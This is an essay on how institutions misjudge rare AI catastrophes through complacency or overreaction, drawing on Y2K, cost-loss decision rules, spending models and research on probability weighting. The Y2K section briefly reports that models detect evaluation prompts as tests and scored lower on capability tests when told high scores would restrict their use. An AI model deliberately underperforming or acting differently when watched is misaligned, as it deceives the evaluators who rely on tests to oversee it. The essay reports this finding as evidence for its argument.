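# Complacency and Overreaction in Responses to Unlikely AI Catastrophes

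## Two ways to get a rare catastrophe wrong

An extreme low-probability risk is a possible event that would cause very large losses, that people judge unlikely in any given year, and that has little or no track record. A large asteroid strike is the standard example. Many researchers would now add catastrophes caused by artificial intelligence (AI), though others dispute that these are unlikely. Institutions can err by treating such an event as impossible and not preparing for it, or by treating it as imminent and adopting measures more burdensome than the danger warrants.

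The AI events at issue vary widely. One is mass-casualty misuse, where someone uses an AI system to help build a biological or chemical weapon or to run a destructive cyberattack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, records that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Another is critical infrastructure failure, where AI systems that companies have connected to power grids, payment networks or cloud computing platforms break down, perhaps many of them in the same way at once. A third is loss of human control, where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible. Some experts think this could lead to human extinction, while others consider loss of control itself implausible.

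None of these has happened on a catastrophic scale, so nobody can estimate the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic from past losses, the way a motor insurer uses last year's crashes to set next year's premiums. Smaller harms do leave records, since criminals already use AI in cyberattacks. But those records are of little use for estimating the risk of mass death, and a new generation of models may do things that the last one could not. For the worst cases, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

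Some people conclude that nobody should attach a probability to such events. *Why They Disagree* (2025), which breaks arguments about AI risk into chains of reasoning, attributes to two speakers the view that a valid estimate needs past occurrences and a known mechanism. This is a reasonable position on probability, but it doesn't help a minister who must choose between acting and doing nothing, because it rules out "very unlikely" as well as "quite likely". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the minister's difficulty the "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may impose useless or harmful rules, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

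### What counts as an error

Complacency means doing less about a risk than its likelihood, its severity and the available remedies justify. Overreaction means taking measures whose drawbacks, including any new risks they create, outweigh the expected harm they prevent. Expected harm is the probability of an event multiplied by the harm it would cause.

Suppose an event would cost $100 billion, and a $500 million programme would halve its probability. If that probability is 10%, the programme removes $5 billion of expected loss, and a government that refuses to pay is complacent. If it is 0.01%, the programme removes $5 million, and paying for it is an overreaction. The break-even point is 1%. (Whether plain expected loss is the right yardstick when the loss might be humanity itself is a separate argument.)

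Both definitions refer to what people knew, or could reasonably have found out, when they decided, not to what happened afterwards. The decision theorist Ward Edwards wrote in 1984 that a decision is "a bet", and one judges a bet by its stakes and odds.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but that kills 8% of patients. The students read two versions of the story, spaced well apart. On average, they rated the decision 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, though the physician had known the same things in both versions. Aiyer, Kam and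 colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found larger effects, of roughly 0.8 to 1.1 standard deviations. Part of the increase is probably because each person now saw only one outcome, and so had no earlier answer to be consistent with. Even participants who said that outcomes should not count rated decisions higher when they turned out well.

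Outcomes still provide some evidence. Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result can suggest that the decision maker knew of a danger and ignored it, and that a series of similar decisions can show whether the assumed odds were right. But there is no long series to examine for a rare catastrophe, and a short one reveals little. According to Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, NASA's managers aimed for a catastrophic failure in 1 of every 100,000 space shuttle launches, while its engineers put the risk nearer 1 in 100. Twenty safe launches in a row have an 82% chance of happening if the engineers are right, and are almost certain if the managers have met their target. Twenty safe launches would therefore barely help anyone choose between the two figures, even though they differ by a factor of a thousand.

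Crossing the decision with the outcome gives four cases. None of them identifies an error by itself:

| | The event happens | The event does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| **Acted** | Too little, too late (complacency); a sound effort that failed; or costly measures that missed the real danger (overreaction) | Prevention worked; the danger never justified the cost (overreaction); or the effort was too small and luck held (complacency) |
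| **Did not act** | Complacency; or a reasonable bet that lost | Reasonable restraint; or complacency that luck covered up |

Complacency can occur in any of the four cells, and overreaction in either cell of the top row. Because the event is rare, nearly all experience falls in the right-hand column, where a well-judged programme looks the same as a wasteful one.

### The year-2000 bug

When prevention succeeds, no disaster happens, so the effort looks wasted afterwards. This is the preparedness paradox, and the usual example is the year-2000 computer bug, or Y2K. Programmers had long saved storage space by writing years with two digits, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate ages, expiry dates and intervals. The bug could strike many systems at once, and people feared for power, water and bank records. The United States spent about $100 billion on repairs. Worldwide estimates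 range from $300 billion to $500 billion but rest on weak evidence. On 1 January 2000 hundreds of faults appeared, technicians fixed most of them quickly, and nothing vital broke. The idea soon spread that consultants had invented the problem.

Thomas (2017), in *What Really Happened in Y2K?*, argues that the repairs were needed. He led the consulting firm Deloitte's international Y2K work, so he had a stake in the answer, but his best evidence is from tests that companies ran before 2000. In 1997 Chrysler shut down an assembly plant and set its clocks to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. A Swedish nuclear utility ran a similar test in 1998, and the computers shut down the reactor. One in ten Visa card machines could not handle cards that expired after 1999. Some faults remained in 2000. That January, a pathology system used in nine hospitals began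 miscalculating dates of birth, and more than 150 pregnant women received wrong results about their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

Other test results are more ambiguous. The food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers, found date functions in about 83 of them, and found faults in 4% of those, or about three. Kraft considered every controller critical to safety or quality, so three faults mattered, but finding them required testing all 832.

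The sceptics' case rests on the countries and organisations that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and in *The Y2K scare*, Quiggin (2005) observes that Italy came through unharmed, as did small firms and schools that had made no preparations. Quiggin, an Australian economist who had published his doubts in the press in 1999, also argues from what people could have known beforehand, which is the right test. The consultancy Gartner had predicted that 35% of failures would come during 1999, as organisations entered their 2000 financial year, but nobody reported the failure of a critical system. Quiggin argues that most organisations should by then have switched to "fix on failure", repairing things as they broke, and kept the intensive work for systems that had to keep running.

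He attributes the overspending to fear of blame. A manager who recommended waiting would gain little by being right and might face a lawsuit if anything failed, while one who recommended checking everything ran no such risk, because a quiet New Year would count as a success. In the preparedness paradox, the public may mistakenly take a quiet outcome as proof that the money was wasted. The people who spent it can make the opposite mistake and take the same outcome as proof that they spent it well.

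Defenders of the repairs argue that Italy benefited from work done elsewhere. The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax* points out that software patches went out worldwide, so those who prepared also protected others. By Thomas's account, automated tools had also cut the price of correcting a line of code from a dollar or two to a few pennies, so latecomers could catch up cheaply. Italy did make some preparations, and the figures he cites put its 1999 spending at $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. Quiggin replies that if shared patches were enough, the painstaking inspection of individual devices can't have been crucial, and asks why Australia shouldn't have waited too. Perhaps it could have, but somebody had to pay for the tools before latecomers could use them.

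*Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the U.S. Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, defends the Y2K spending, rightly judging it by what testimony and research had shown in 1998 and early 1999. It also records that some of that research was far off. Early projections were that 2% to 3% of embedded chips (the small processors inside lifts, pumps and other equipment) would fail, but testing in the last quarter of 1999 pointed to 0.001%. The committee had been fairly calm about the United States. Internet Scout's summary of the committee's first report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, quotes the phrase "a bump in the road". The committee expected the serious trouble abroad and worried especially about Russian nuclear power and missile systems. Little went wrong abroad either, which it found "somewhat surprising".

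On this evidence, repairing critical systems looks sound, and the two camps are closer on that than one would expect from the argument over a "hoax". Quiggin favoured a vigorous effort on critical systems, and Thomas grants that suppliers and consultants exaggerated the threat to sell their services. The most likely overreaction was continuing to pay for blanket checks of minor systems in 1999, after the evidence had turned against such checks. Nobody knows how much money organisations spent on them. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars overall, and its government's 17-page report on the programme did not attempt to compare costs and benefits.

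AI risks will be harder to judge than Y2K was. The bug had a fixed date, engineers could rehearse it by turning a clock forward, and countries that had prepared less offered a rough comparison. An engineered epidemic or an uncontrollable AI system would have no date known in advance and might leave no unaffected country for comparison. Rehearsals are also less reliable for AI, because leading models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, whereas a reactor's computer runs the same way in a drill. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes experiments in which models scored lower on capability tests after researchers told them that high scores would restrict their use.

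The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener considers this inability to learn from experience the best argument for acting in advance, better than uncertainty itself. But he warns in *The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) that precaution against one catastrophe can draw effort away from more important risks or make a different catastrophe more likely.

### Whether the probability is low

Published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% to above 10%, so calling it a low-probability risk is itself a disputed judgment. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, analyses the answers of 1,321 AI researchers to a question about the chance that AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The answers ranged from 0% to 100%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Without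 the most extreme tenth of answers, the range was still 0% to 70%.

Other surveys use a lower threshold for catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds, letting them read one another's anonymous reasons and revise their answers. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if organisations and governments carried on as usual. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. A loss of $100 billion is about what the United States spent on Y2K repairs, and is far less severe than extinction. Saeri and colleagues caution that their percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies.

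With such a spread, one expert could consider the imaginary $500 million programme that broke even at 1% a bargain, while another considered it a waste. Even when people accept a probability, somebody has to decide how much spending or restriction it justifies. People ignore some small chances and inflate others, and the words and comparisons used to present a number shift their judgement again. Campaigners, companies and officials then turn the resulting alarm into law, or fail to. Public health agencies, nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and insurers have faced the same sequence with older dangers, and have built alert levels, accident calculations, stress tests and priced scenarios to keep the response in proportion.

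## How much a small chance of catastrophe justifies

Meteorologists use a simple test, the cost-loss rule, to work out when a forecast should change what people do. A fruit grower can pay a cost C to heat an orchard, or do nothing and risk losing a crop worth L to frost. If the probability of frost is p, doing nothing has an expected loss of p × L, while heating costs C whatever the weather. Heating is the cheaper choice when p × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by L gives the rule, which is to act when

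p > C / L

Suppose pausing work on an AI system would cost $1 billion and would prevent a possible catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. The threshold for pausing is then a 0.1% probability of catastrophe ($1 billion divided by $1 trillion), and a government should pause if it thinks the probability is higher.

Few measures are sure to work. If the pause removed only half the risk, the threshold would double to 0.2%. If it only postponed the catastrophe by six months, the threshold would be far higher, unless people used that time to make the system safer. In general, the threshold is C / (e × L), where e is the share of the risk the measure removes. The imaginary $500 million programme in the previous section halved the risk of a $100 billion loss, so it broke even at 1%.

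Across the range of published estimates, which spans a factor of 1,000 or more, the pause goes from a waste of money to a bargain:

| Probability of the catastrophe | Expected loss averted | Net result of the $1 billion pause |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $0.1 billion | −$0.9 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 billion | breaks even |
| 1% | $10 billion | +$9 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | +$99 billion |

Underestimating the risk can cost far more than overestimating it. A government that acts on an estimate of 10% when the right figure is 0.01% wastes $0.9 billion, while one that makes the opposite mistake loses an expected $99 billion. Someone who doesn't know which estimate to believe should average them, weighting each by its credibility. The high estimates then largely determine the average. Even a 1-in-100 chance that the 10% figure is right, with zero risk otherwise, is enough to reach the 0.1% threshold.

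This makes the rule easy to abuse. People can imagine a thousand trillion-dollar disasters, and somebody will give each a 1-in-1,000 chance. Guarding against them all at $1 billion each would cost $1 trillion, most of it wasted if the chances were inflated.

### Putting a value on lives

Governments assess measures that save lives using the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,300 to cut that risk by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $13 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The example below uses $13 million.

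If a catastrophe would kill 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, a programme that cuts its probability by 1 in 100,000 saves 3,400 lives in expectation. At $13 million per life, the programme is worth about $44 billion, or $130 per American. This value depends on how much the programme reduces the probability, not on how likely the catastrophe was to begin with, so a large risk that nobody can reduce justifies no spending.

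If the reduction is really 1 in 100 million, the programme saves an expected 3.4 lives and is worth $44 million. If it is 1 in 100, the programme saves an expected 3.4 million lives and is worth $44 trillion, which is more than the United States produces in a year. Officials couldn't determine by experiment which of the three figures is right. The method is also unsuited to the largest figure, because people who would pay $130 to avoid a tiny risk can't pay $130,000 to avoid one a thousand times greater, at least not in a single year. For large risks, economists need a model of how much people can give up, and over how long.

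### What governments should spend

Shulman and Thornley apply the method to a real list of measures. They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people, and take their main probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is 17% a century, or about 1.85% a decade. On those figures, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

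Shulman and Thornley's programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. It includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network to look for new pathogens in wastewater, arms control and research on AI safety. They assume it would cut the risk of global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. They value each life at only $7 million, discount future benefits at 7% a year, and suppose all the benefits come at the end of the decade. Even so, the benefits are worth $646 billion. With assumptions they consider more reasonable, including a cut of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. These estimates exclude benefits to foreigners and future generations, because Shulman and Thornley want to show that the case for prevention does not depend on longtermism, here the view that losing all future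 generations would be an overwhelming moral loss.

The weak point is the estimate that the programme would cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points. It rests on a judgement that, in a large set of imagined worlds that fit everything now known about ours, the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least 1 in 1,000. That is plausible, but it hasn't been measured. On the cautious figures, the programme breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if the true reduction were half the estimate. On the favourable figures, it would still break even if the estimate were 20 times too high. If the estimate were 1,000 times too high, $400 billion of spending would bring only about $8 billion of benefits.

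AI is also a small part of the programme, accounting for at most $10 billion of about $320 billion in listed costs. Pandemic defences account for most of the rest, and Shulman and Thornley have a stronger argument for them. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly chance of another such pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the defences cost. No past AI disaster could support the AI spending in the same way.

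The economist Charles Jones considers AI alone. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, derives a condition for the best share of income, s, to spend on reducing the risk of extinction:

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, or about 180. If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, both of which Jones considers low, the justified spending is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8% of national income.

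Jones's full model gives much larger amounts. In the main case, AI has a 1% chance of causing extinction after ten years, spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different assumptions. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of runs. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year (Gilson, 2026).

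In a third of the runs, however, the best amount was zero. By Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent in the main case buys about three dollars' worth of safety. If the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, that dollar buys only 30 cents' worth, so a tenfold error in the risk estimate is enough to change the best budget from 15.8% of GDP to nothing. The averages also depend on ranges that Jones chose, such as 0% to 2% for the risk, and nobody has data on how far money reduces the risk of extinction. His results support the conditional claim that if the risk is around 1% and spending can reduce it appreciably, the right budget is very large. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he admits there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount.

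### Losses without a ceiling

Both of these calculations treat extinction as a large number of individual deaths, which keeps the loss finite. The economist Martin Weitzman considered losses with no clear upper limit in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). His "dismal theorem", developed for global warming, combines two ideas. The first is that we can estimate fairly well from records how often ordinary outcomes happen, but can learn little about extremes. An honest estimate should therefore have a "fat tail", meaning that probabilities shrink only slowly as outcomes get worse. The second is that people value each unit of consumption more when they have less, and in the standard formula this value rises without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the worst cases, it rises faster than the probability falls. The expected value of setting aside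 one more unit for the future is then infinite. Taken literally, the theorem implies that society should give up almost everything it has today to guard against disaster.

Weitzman avoids an infinite answer by capping the worst loss with something like a value of statistical life for all of civilisation, so the answer depends on the cap. In one of his examples, a society that values its survival at 1,000 times its consumption should pay about 83% of its consumption to avoid a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe. If it values its survival at only 100 times its consumption, close to the ratio for an ordinary statistical life, the same formula gives about 33%.

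William Nordhaus, who pioneered the economics of climate change, replied that the theorem holds only under narrow conditions. Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, concludes that they do not apply to a wide range of uncertain situations, and a later draft, Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, explains why. A fat tail is not enough by itself: either the tail has to be very fat, or people have to be very averse to risk. The standard formula also has absurd consequences near zero consumption. If deflecting an asteroid cost $10 trillion, society would have to pay it however tiny the chance of an impact, even if that chance were 1 divided by a 1 followed by a million zeros. Nordhaus then examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Severe falls were common, but the tail was too thin to produce the infinite result unless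 people are more risk-averse than they normally appear to be. (This evidence has limited bearing on extinction, since the record consists entirely of countries that survived.)

Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, replies that Nordhaus uses the same formula in his own climate models, so if it gives absurd results in extreme cases, his results are fragile too. Capping the loss only replaces infinity with a large number that depends on where the economist sets the cap. *Testing the dismal theorem*, a later statistical check, found mixed support for the theorem even for climate change. Two of the three climate-economy models it examined gave no support, and the third supported the theorem under some assumptions, mainly low discount rates.

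Both men mention AI in passing as a possible case, Weitzman as "runaway computer systems" and Nordhaus as "robotic enslavement". There are no well-tested models of AI catastrophe on which to run such a check. But Nordhaus also points out that the theorem doesn't include policies, and that even an unlimited loss should not affect a decision if no available measure can change its probability. This applies to AI too, so a frightening worst case doesn't justify a measure until somebody explains how the measure would make that case less likely. Weitzman warned against being either "overawed" or "underawed" by his theorem, and did not want economists to abandon cost-benefit analysis because of it.

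### Whether anyone knows the probability

A more basic objection is that nobody can supply the p in the rule. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways. Astronomers can justify one for large asteroid impacts because they have seen many small impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones happen. Human extinction caused by AI has no past cases, and there is no established theory for estimating its probability.

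Narayanan and Kapoor show why a forecaster's good record on other questions doesn't validate their estimates for rare events. Suppose one forecaster knows the true probability of everything, and another knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take on the order of 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better.

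Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a 2022 forecasting tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" (people with proven skill at predicting political and economic events) spent months trying to persuade one another. The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. Wording the questions differently might also have changed the estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development on the basis of such estimates, because a state that limits people's freedom owes them a justification they can reasonably accept. They favour policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible.

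A reader commenting on the essay replies that if the forecasts are worthless, nobody can be confident that restrictions are unnecessary either, and that governments should also check whether their policies would work if the risk were high. The cost-loss rule supports the reader, because a government that turns down the $1 billion pause is in effect betting that the probability is below 0.1%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. That is a reasonable principle of legitimate government, but it doesn't show that the probability is that low.

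The rule also does not require a precise probability, only knowledge of whether the probability is above or below the threshold. When a measure requires little sacrifice, its threshold may be below nearly every serious estimate, and then the disagreement between experts hardly matters. When a measure requires great sacrifice, as stopping AI development altogether clearly would, the threshold may fall in the middle of the estimates, and then the objection applies fully.

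Another reader pointed out that a person's p(doom), their stated probability that AI causes human extinction or something comparable, already includes a guess about what people will do to prevent it. Astronomers can estimate the risk from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it. AI has no such natural baseline, because companies make their systems more controllable as an ordinary part of building a useful product. Even an accurate p(doom) of 5% therefore isn't enough to work out how much a particular law would change the risk, which is the quantity the rule requires.

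Investigation is among the cheapest measures, and the philosopher Huw Price argues that the bar for it should be low. In the same article that discusses the space shuttle, he says that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Suppose a $10 million inquiry had a 10% chance of finding a cheap way to prevent the $1 trillion catastrophe. It would be worth funding if the probability of catastrophe were above 0.01%, a tenth of the threshold for the pause. Experts who think AI catastrophe very unlikely could therefore still support studying it. But an inquiry is worth paying for only if its findings could change what somebody does, and setting a low bar for investigating a danger doesn't justify setting a low bar for banning something.

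### Deciding without probabilities

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The best known is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If unrestricted AI development could end in extinction and a pause could at worst make everyone poorer, the pause is the maximin choice, even if the chance of extinction is one in a billion.

The economist John Harsanyi gave the classic objection to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, in 1975. Someone in New York with a dull, badly paid job is offered a much better one in Chicago, but would have to fly there. The worst outcome of going is death in a plane crash, so maximin requires staying at home, however safe the flight. Defenders of maximin answer that it suits only special conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, building on John Rawls, limits it to cases where people lack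 reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the safe option guarantees, and face a realistic threat of an unacceptable outcome. The first condition fits AI catastrophe fairly well. The second is doubtful, since a person with an incurable disease may care a great deal about what AI might do for medicine. Experts disagree about whether the third is met.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposes a middle course, the catastrophic harm precautionary principle. Under it, regulators should at least weigh improbable catastrophes by their expected loss rather than dismiss them as remote. They may also pay extra for a margin of safety, as people do when they buy insurance. When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein allows something close to maximin, provided that regulators look for cheap measures and consider the risks that the precautions themselves create.

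That last condition comes from his criticism of stronger precautionary principles, under which governments should avoid any activity that might cause serious harm. He argues that taken literally they forbid everything, because regulation and inaction carry risks too. Maximin has the same problem if a pause could also end in extinction, for instance because humanity then lacked an AI-designed vaccine against an engineered virus. Both options would have the same worst outcome, and the only way to choose between them would be to compare how likely each was to lead to it. Sunstein's version avoids this by using probabilities wherever people have them. But it doesn't specify how large the margin of safety should be, so two regulators could follow it faithfully and reach very different policies.

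### What precaution gives up, and what waiting buys

The simple rule leaves out the benefits a precaution can delay and the risks it can create. The expected losses from both should be added to C. If the $1 billion pause also delayed medicines worth $4 billion, its threshold would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. If it also let a less careful developer take the lead, adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a different trillion-dollar catastrophe, the threshold would rise to 0.6%.

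The benefits of AI can be large enough to change how much precaution a small chance of catastrophe justifies. In slides from November, Jones (2025) considers an AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Under one standard assumption, they should accept a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that a fourth television adds little to an already comfortable life, the acceptable risk falls to 2% or less. But if AI would also halve death rates by curing diseases such as cancer, the acceptable risk is about 25% even under this second assumption. Jones reasons that dying from AI is no worse for a person than dying from cancer, so only the total risk of death matters. Anyone who thinks extinction is worse than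 the sum of the individual deaths, because it also prevents every later generation, will find 25% far too high.

The mere prospect of regulation can discourage innovation. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) cites research on medical implants which found that patenting fell by 35% after an extension of product liability became possible.

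Waiting is also valuable when a decision is hard to reverse, because people may learn more in the meantime. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch to a new technology sector by sector. The technology grows faster than the old one but may turn out to be harmful, and some sectors that have adopted it cannot switch back. In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming. If one is, it arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster lowers the chance that one is coming, which falls to about 8% after 20 years. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up later, reaching full adoption after about 40 years.

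If the technology grows faster still, the best policy is slower, taking almost 60 years. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay gives up little compared with such large eventual benefits. Acemoglu and Lensman's planner is neutral towards risk, so the caution comes entirely from irreversibility.

The result depends on people learning about the danger by waiting. Gans assumes instead that they learn only by using the technology, and often reaches the opposite conclusion. In a two-period version with no discounting, AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if it proves harmful, damage of 5. Without learning, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of harm is below 20%. If people can discover the harm in the first period and then stop, full adoption is worthwhile up to a 33% chance. If they cannot stop, immediate full adoption makes sense only below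 about 11%.

How much caution the danger justifies therefore depends on which harms people can undo and how they would find out about them. Gans considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which appear once systems are in use and which governments can often respond to afterwards, but nobody could learn from human extinction in that way. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose that a regulator first decide whether to release a system immediately or test it in a restricted setting, then use any test results to decide whether to release or withdraw it. Testing allows some learning from use while limiting the damage, but only if the test can reveal the danger and the system cannot cause a catastrophe during the test.

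## Why people ignore or inflate small probabilities

The cost-loss rule gives the right answer only if its user treats a 1% chance as a 1% chance. Many people don't, even in experiments where everyone knows the odds. Some pay as though a 1% chance of a loss were several times larger, while others pay nothing, as though the loss could not happen. Psychologists use the term "probability weighting" for the gap between a stated probability and the weight people give it when they choose. This differs from a mistaken estimate, because someone can know that the chance is exactly 1% and still pay as if it were 4%.

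### How 1% comes to count as 4%

The best-known account of how people misjudge small probabilities is prospect theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1979 and later revised. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992), which presents the revision, reports an experiment with 25 graduate students. The students compared gambles, such as a 1% chance of losing $400, with a series of certain losses and said which they preferred in each case. That gamble has an expected loss of $4, but the median student considered it as bad as losing $14 for sure. The bias reversed for larger chances. The median student considered a 50% chance of losing $200 only as bad as losing $89 for sure, although its expected loss is $100.

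Tversky and Kahneman summarised such answers in a formula for the weight w that a person gives to a probability p:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the weight people give an outcome equals its probability. Lower values of γ raise the weight of small probabilities and reduce the weight of large ones. At the median estimate for losses, 0.69, a 1% chance of a loss gets a weight of about 4%.

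| Probability of the loss | Weight (γ = 0.69) | Weight divided by probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 17 |
| 1% | 4.0% | 4 |
| 5% | 11% | 2.2 |
| 50% | 45% | 0.9 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.95 |

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people notice a change in probability most when it starts from impossibility or ends in certainty. Going from 0% to 10% feels like a bigger step than going from 30% to 40%. Once people have registered a risk at all, further increases in its probability have too little effect. Between the first two rows of the table, the probability rises a hundredfold, but the weight rises only 23-fold.

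If a $1 trillion catastrophe has a probability of 0.01%, the imaginary $1 billion pause averts an expected loss of only $0.1 billion. Someone who weighted that probability at 0.17% would value the pause at $1.7 billion and pay for it. But prospect theory also holds that people feel large losses less than in proportion to their size, which lowers that value. With Tversky and Kahneman's estimate of this effect, the person would value the pause at about $0.7 billion, which is still seven times the expected loss but less than the pause's price.

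However, the 0.01% row deserves little trust, because Tversky and Kahneman vouch for the formula only between 5% and 95% and didn't test any chance below 1%. They also warn that "very small probabilities can be either greatly overweighted or neglected altogether", a point they had already made in 1979. Even among their 25 students, 3 mostly preferred to run the risk when the chance of a loss was 10% or less.

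### Nothing, or far too much

In insurance experiments, some people ignored a small risk that others inflated. McClelland, Schulze and Coursey (1993), in *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards*, had people bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at probabilities from 1% to 90%. Average bids were close to the expected loss except at 1%, where some people bid zero and others bid much more than the expected loss of 4 cents. In a second experiment, with a 1% chance of losing $40, bids split the same way over 50 rounds. People probably learned little from the repetition, since someone who faces a 1% risk 50 times has about a 60% chance of never suffering the loss.

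Averages can hide a split like this. If half of a group bid nothing against an expected loss of 40 cents and the other half bid $2, the average bid is $1. A researcher who saw only the average would conclude that people moderately overweight the risk, when half of them ignored it and the other half bid five times the expected loss.

The zero bids don't fit the weighting formula, which implies that people should be especially keen to insure against unlikely losses. *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses* (1977) reports a series of laboratory studies in which people bought more insurance against fairly likely small losses than against unlikely large ones. One possible explanation is that people refuse to protect themselves against risks below some threshold of probability. Kunreuther and Pauly (2004), in *Neglecting Disaster*, suggest that the threshold arises because finding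 out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, which may put people off buying insurance even at a good price.

Ignoring a tiny risk can be sensible for one person on one occasion. Sunstein (2002) describes a study in which 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after being told that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip. But at two trips a day for 55 years, that chance adds up to 1%. Sunstein adds that an individual may reasonably ignore a risk of 1 in 500,000, but if 200 million people each face it, a regulator should expect 400 of them to be harmed.

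Those 400 cases would occur every year or every decade, so the regulator would regularly see evidence that the risk exists. The regulator would see no such evidence of a catastrophe that strikes everyone at once, because there are usually no victims until it happens.

### When the outcome is frightening

The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman, in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* (2016), argues that people struggle to keep "awful" and "unlikely" in mind at once. Because one is a reason to take precautions and the other is a reason not to worry, people focus on one and ignore the other. Which one they ignore depends mainly on how upsetting the situation is. Sandman compares a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across a country with one that has a 1-in-10 chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 within a decade. Expected deaths are the same, but he thinks people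 will probably accept the first hazard and certainly not the second. He also thinks that beyond some limit, people round "extremely unlikely" down to "impossible". This is a practitioner's judgement, and he offers no new data for it.

Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, tested part of the idea. They asked people to imagine an experiment that carried some chance of a $20 penalty, or else of a short, painful but harmless electric shock, and to say what they would pay to avoid taking part. The median answers were:

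| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| **$20 penalty** | $1 | $18 |
| **Electric shock** | $7 | $10 |

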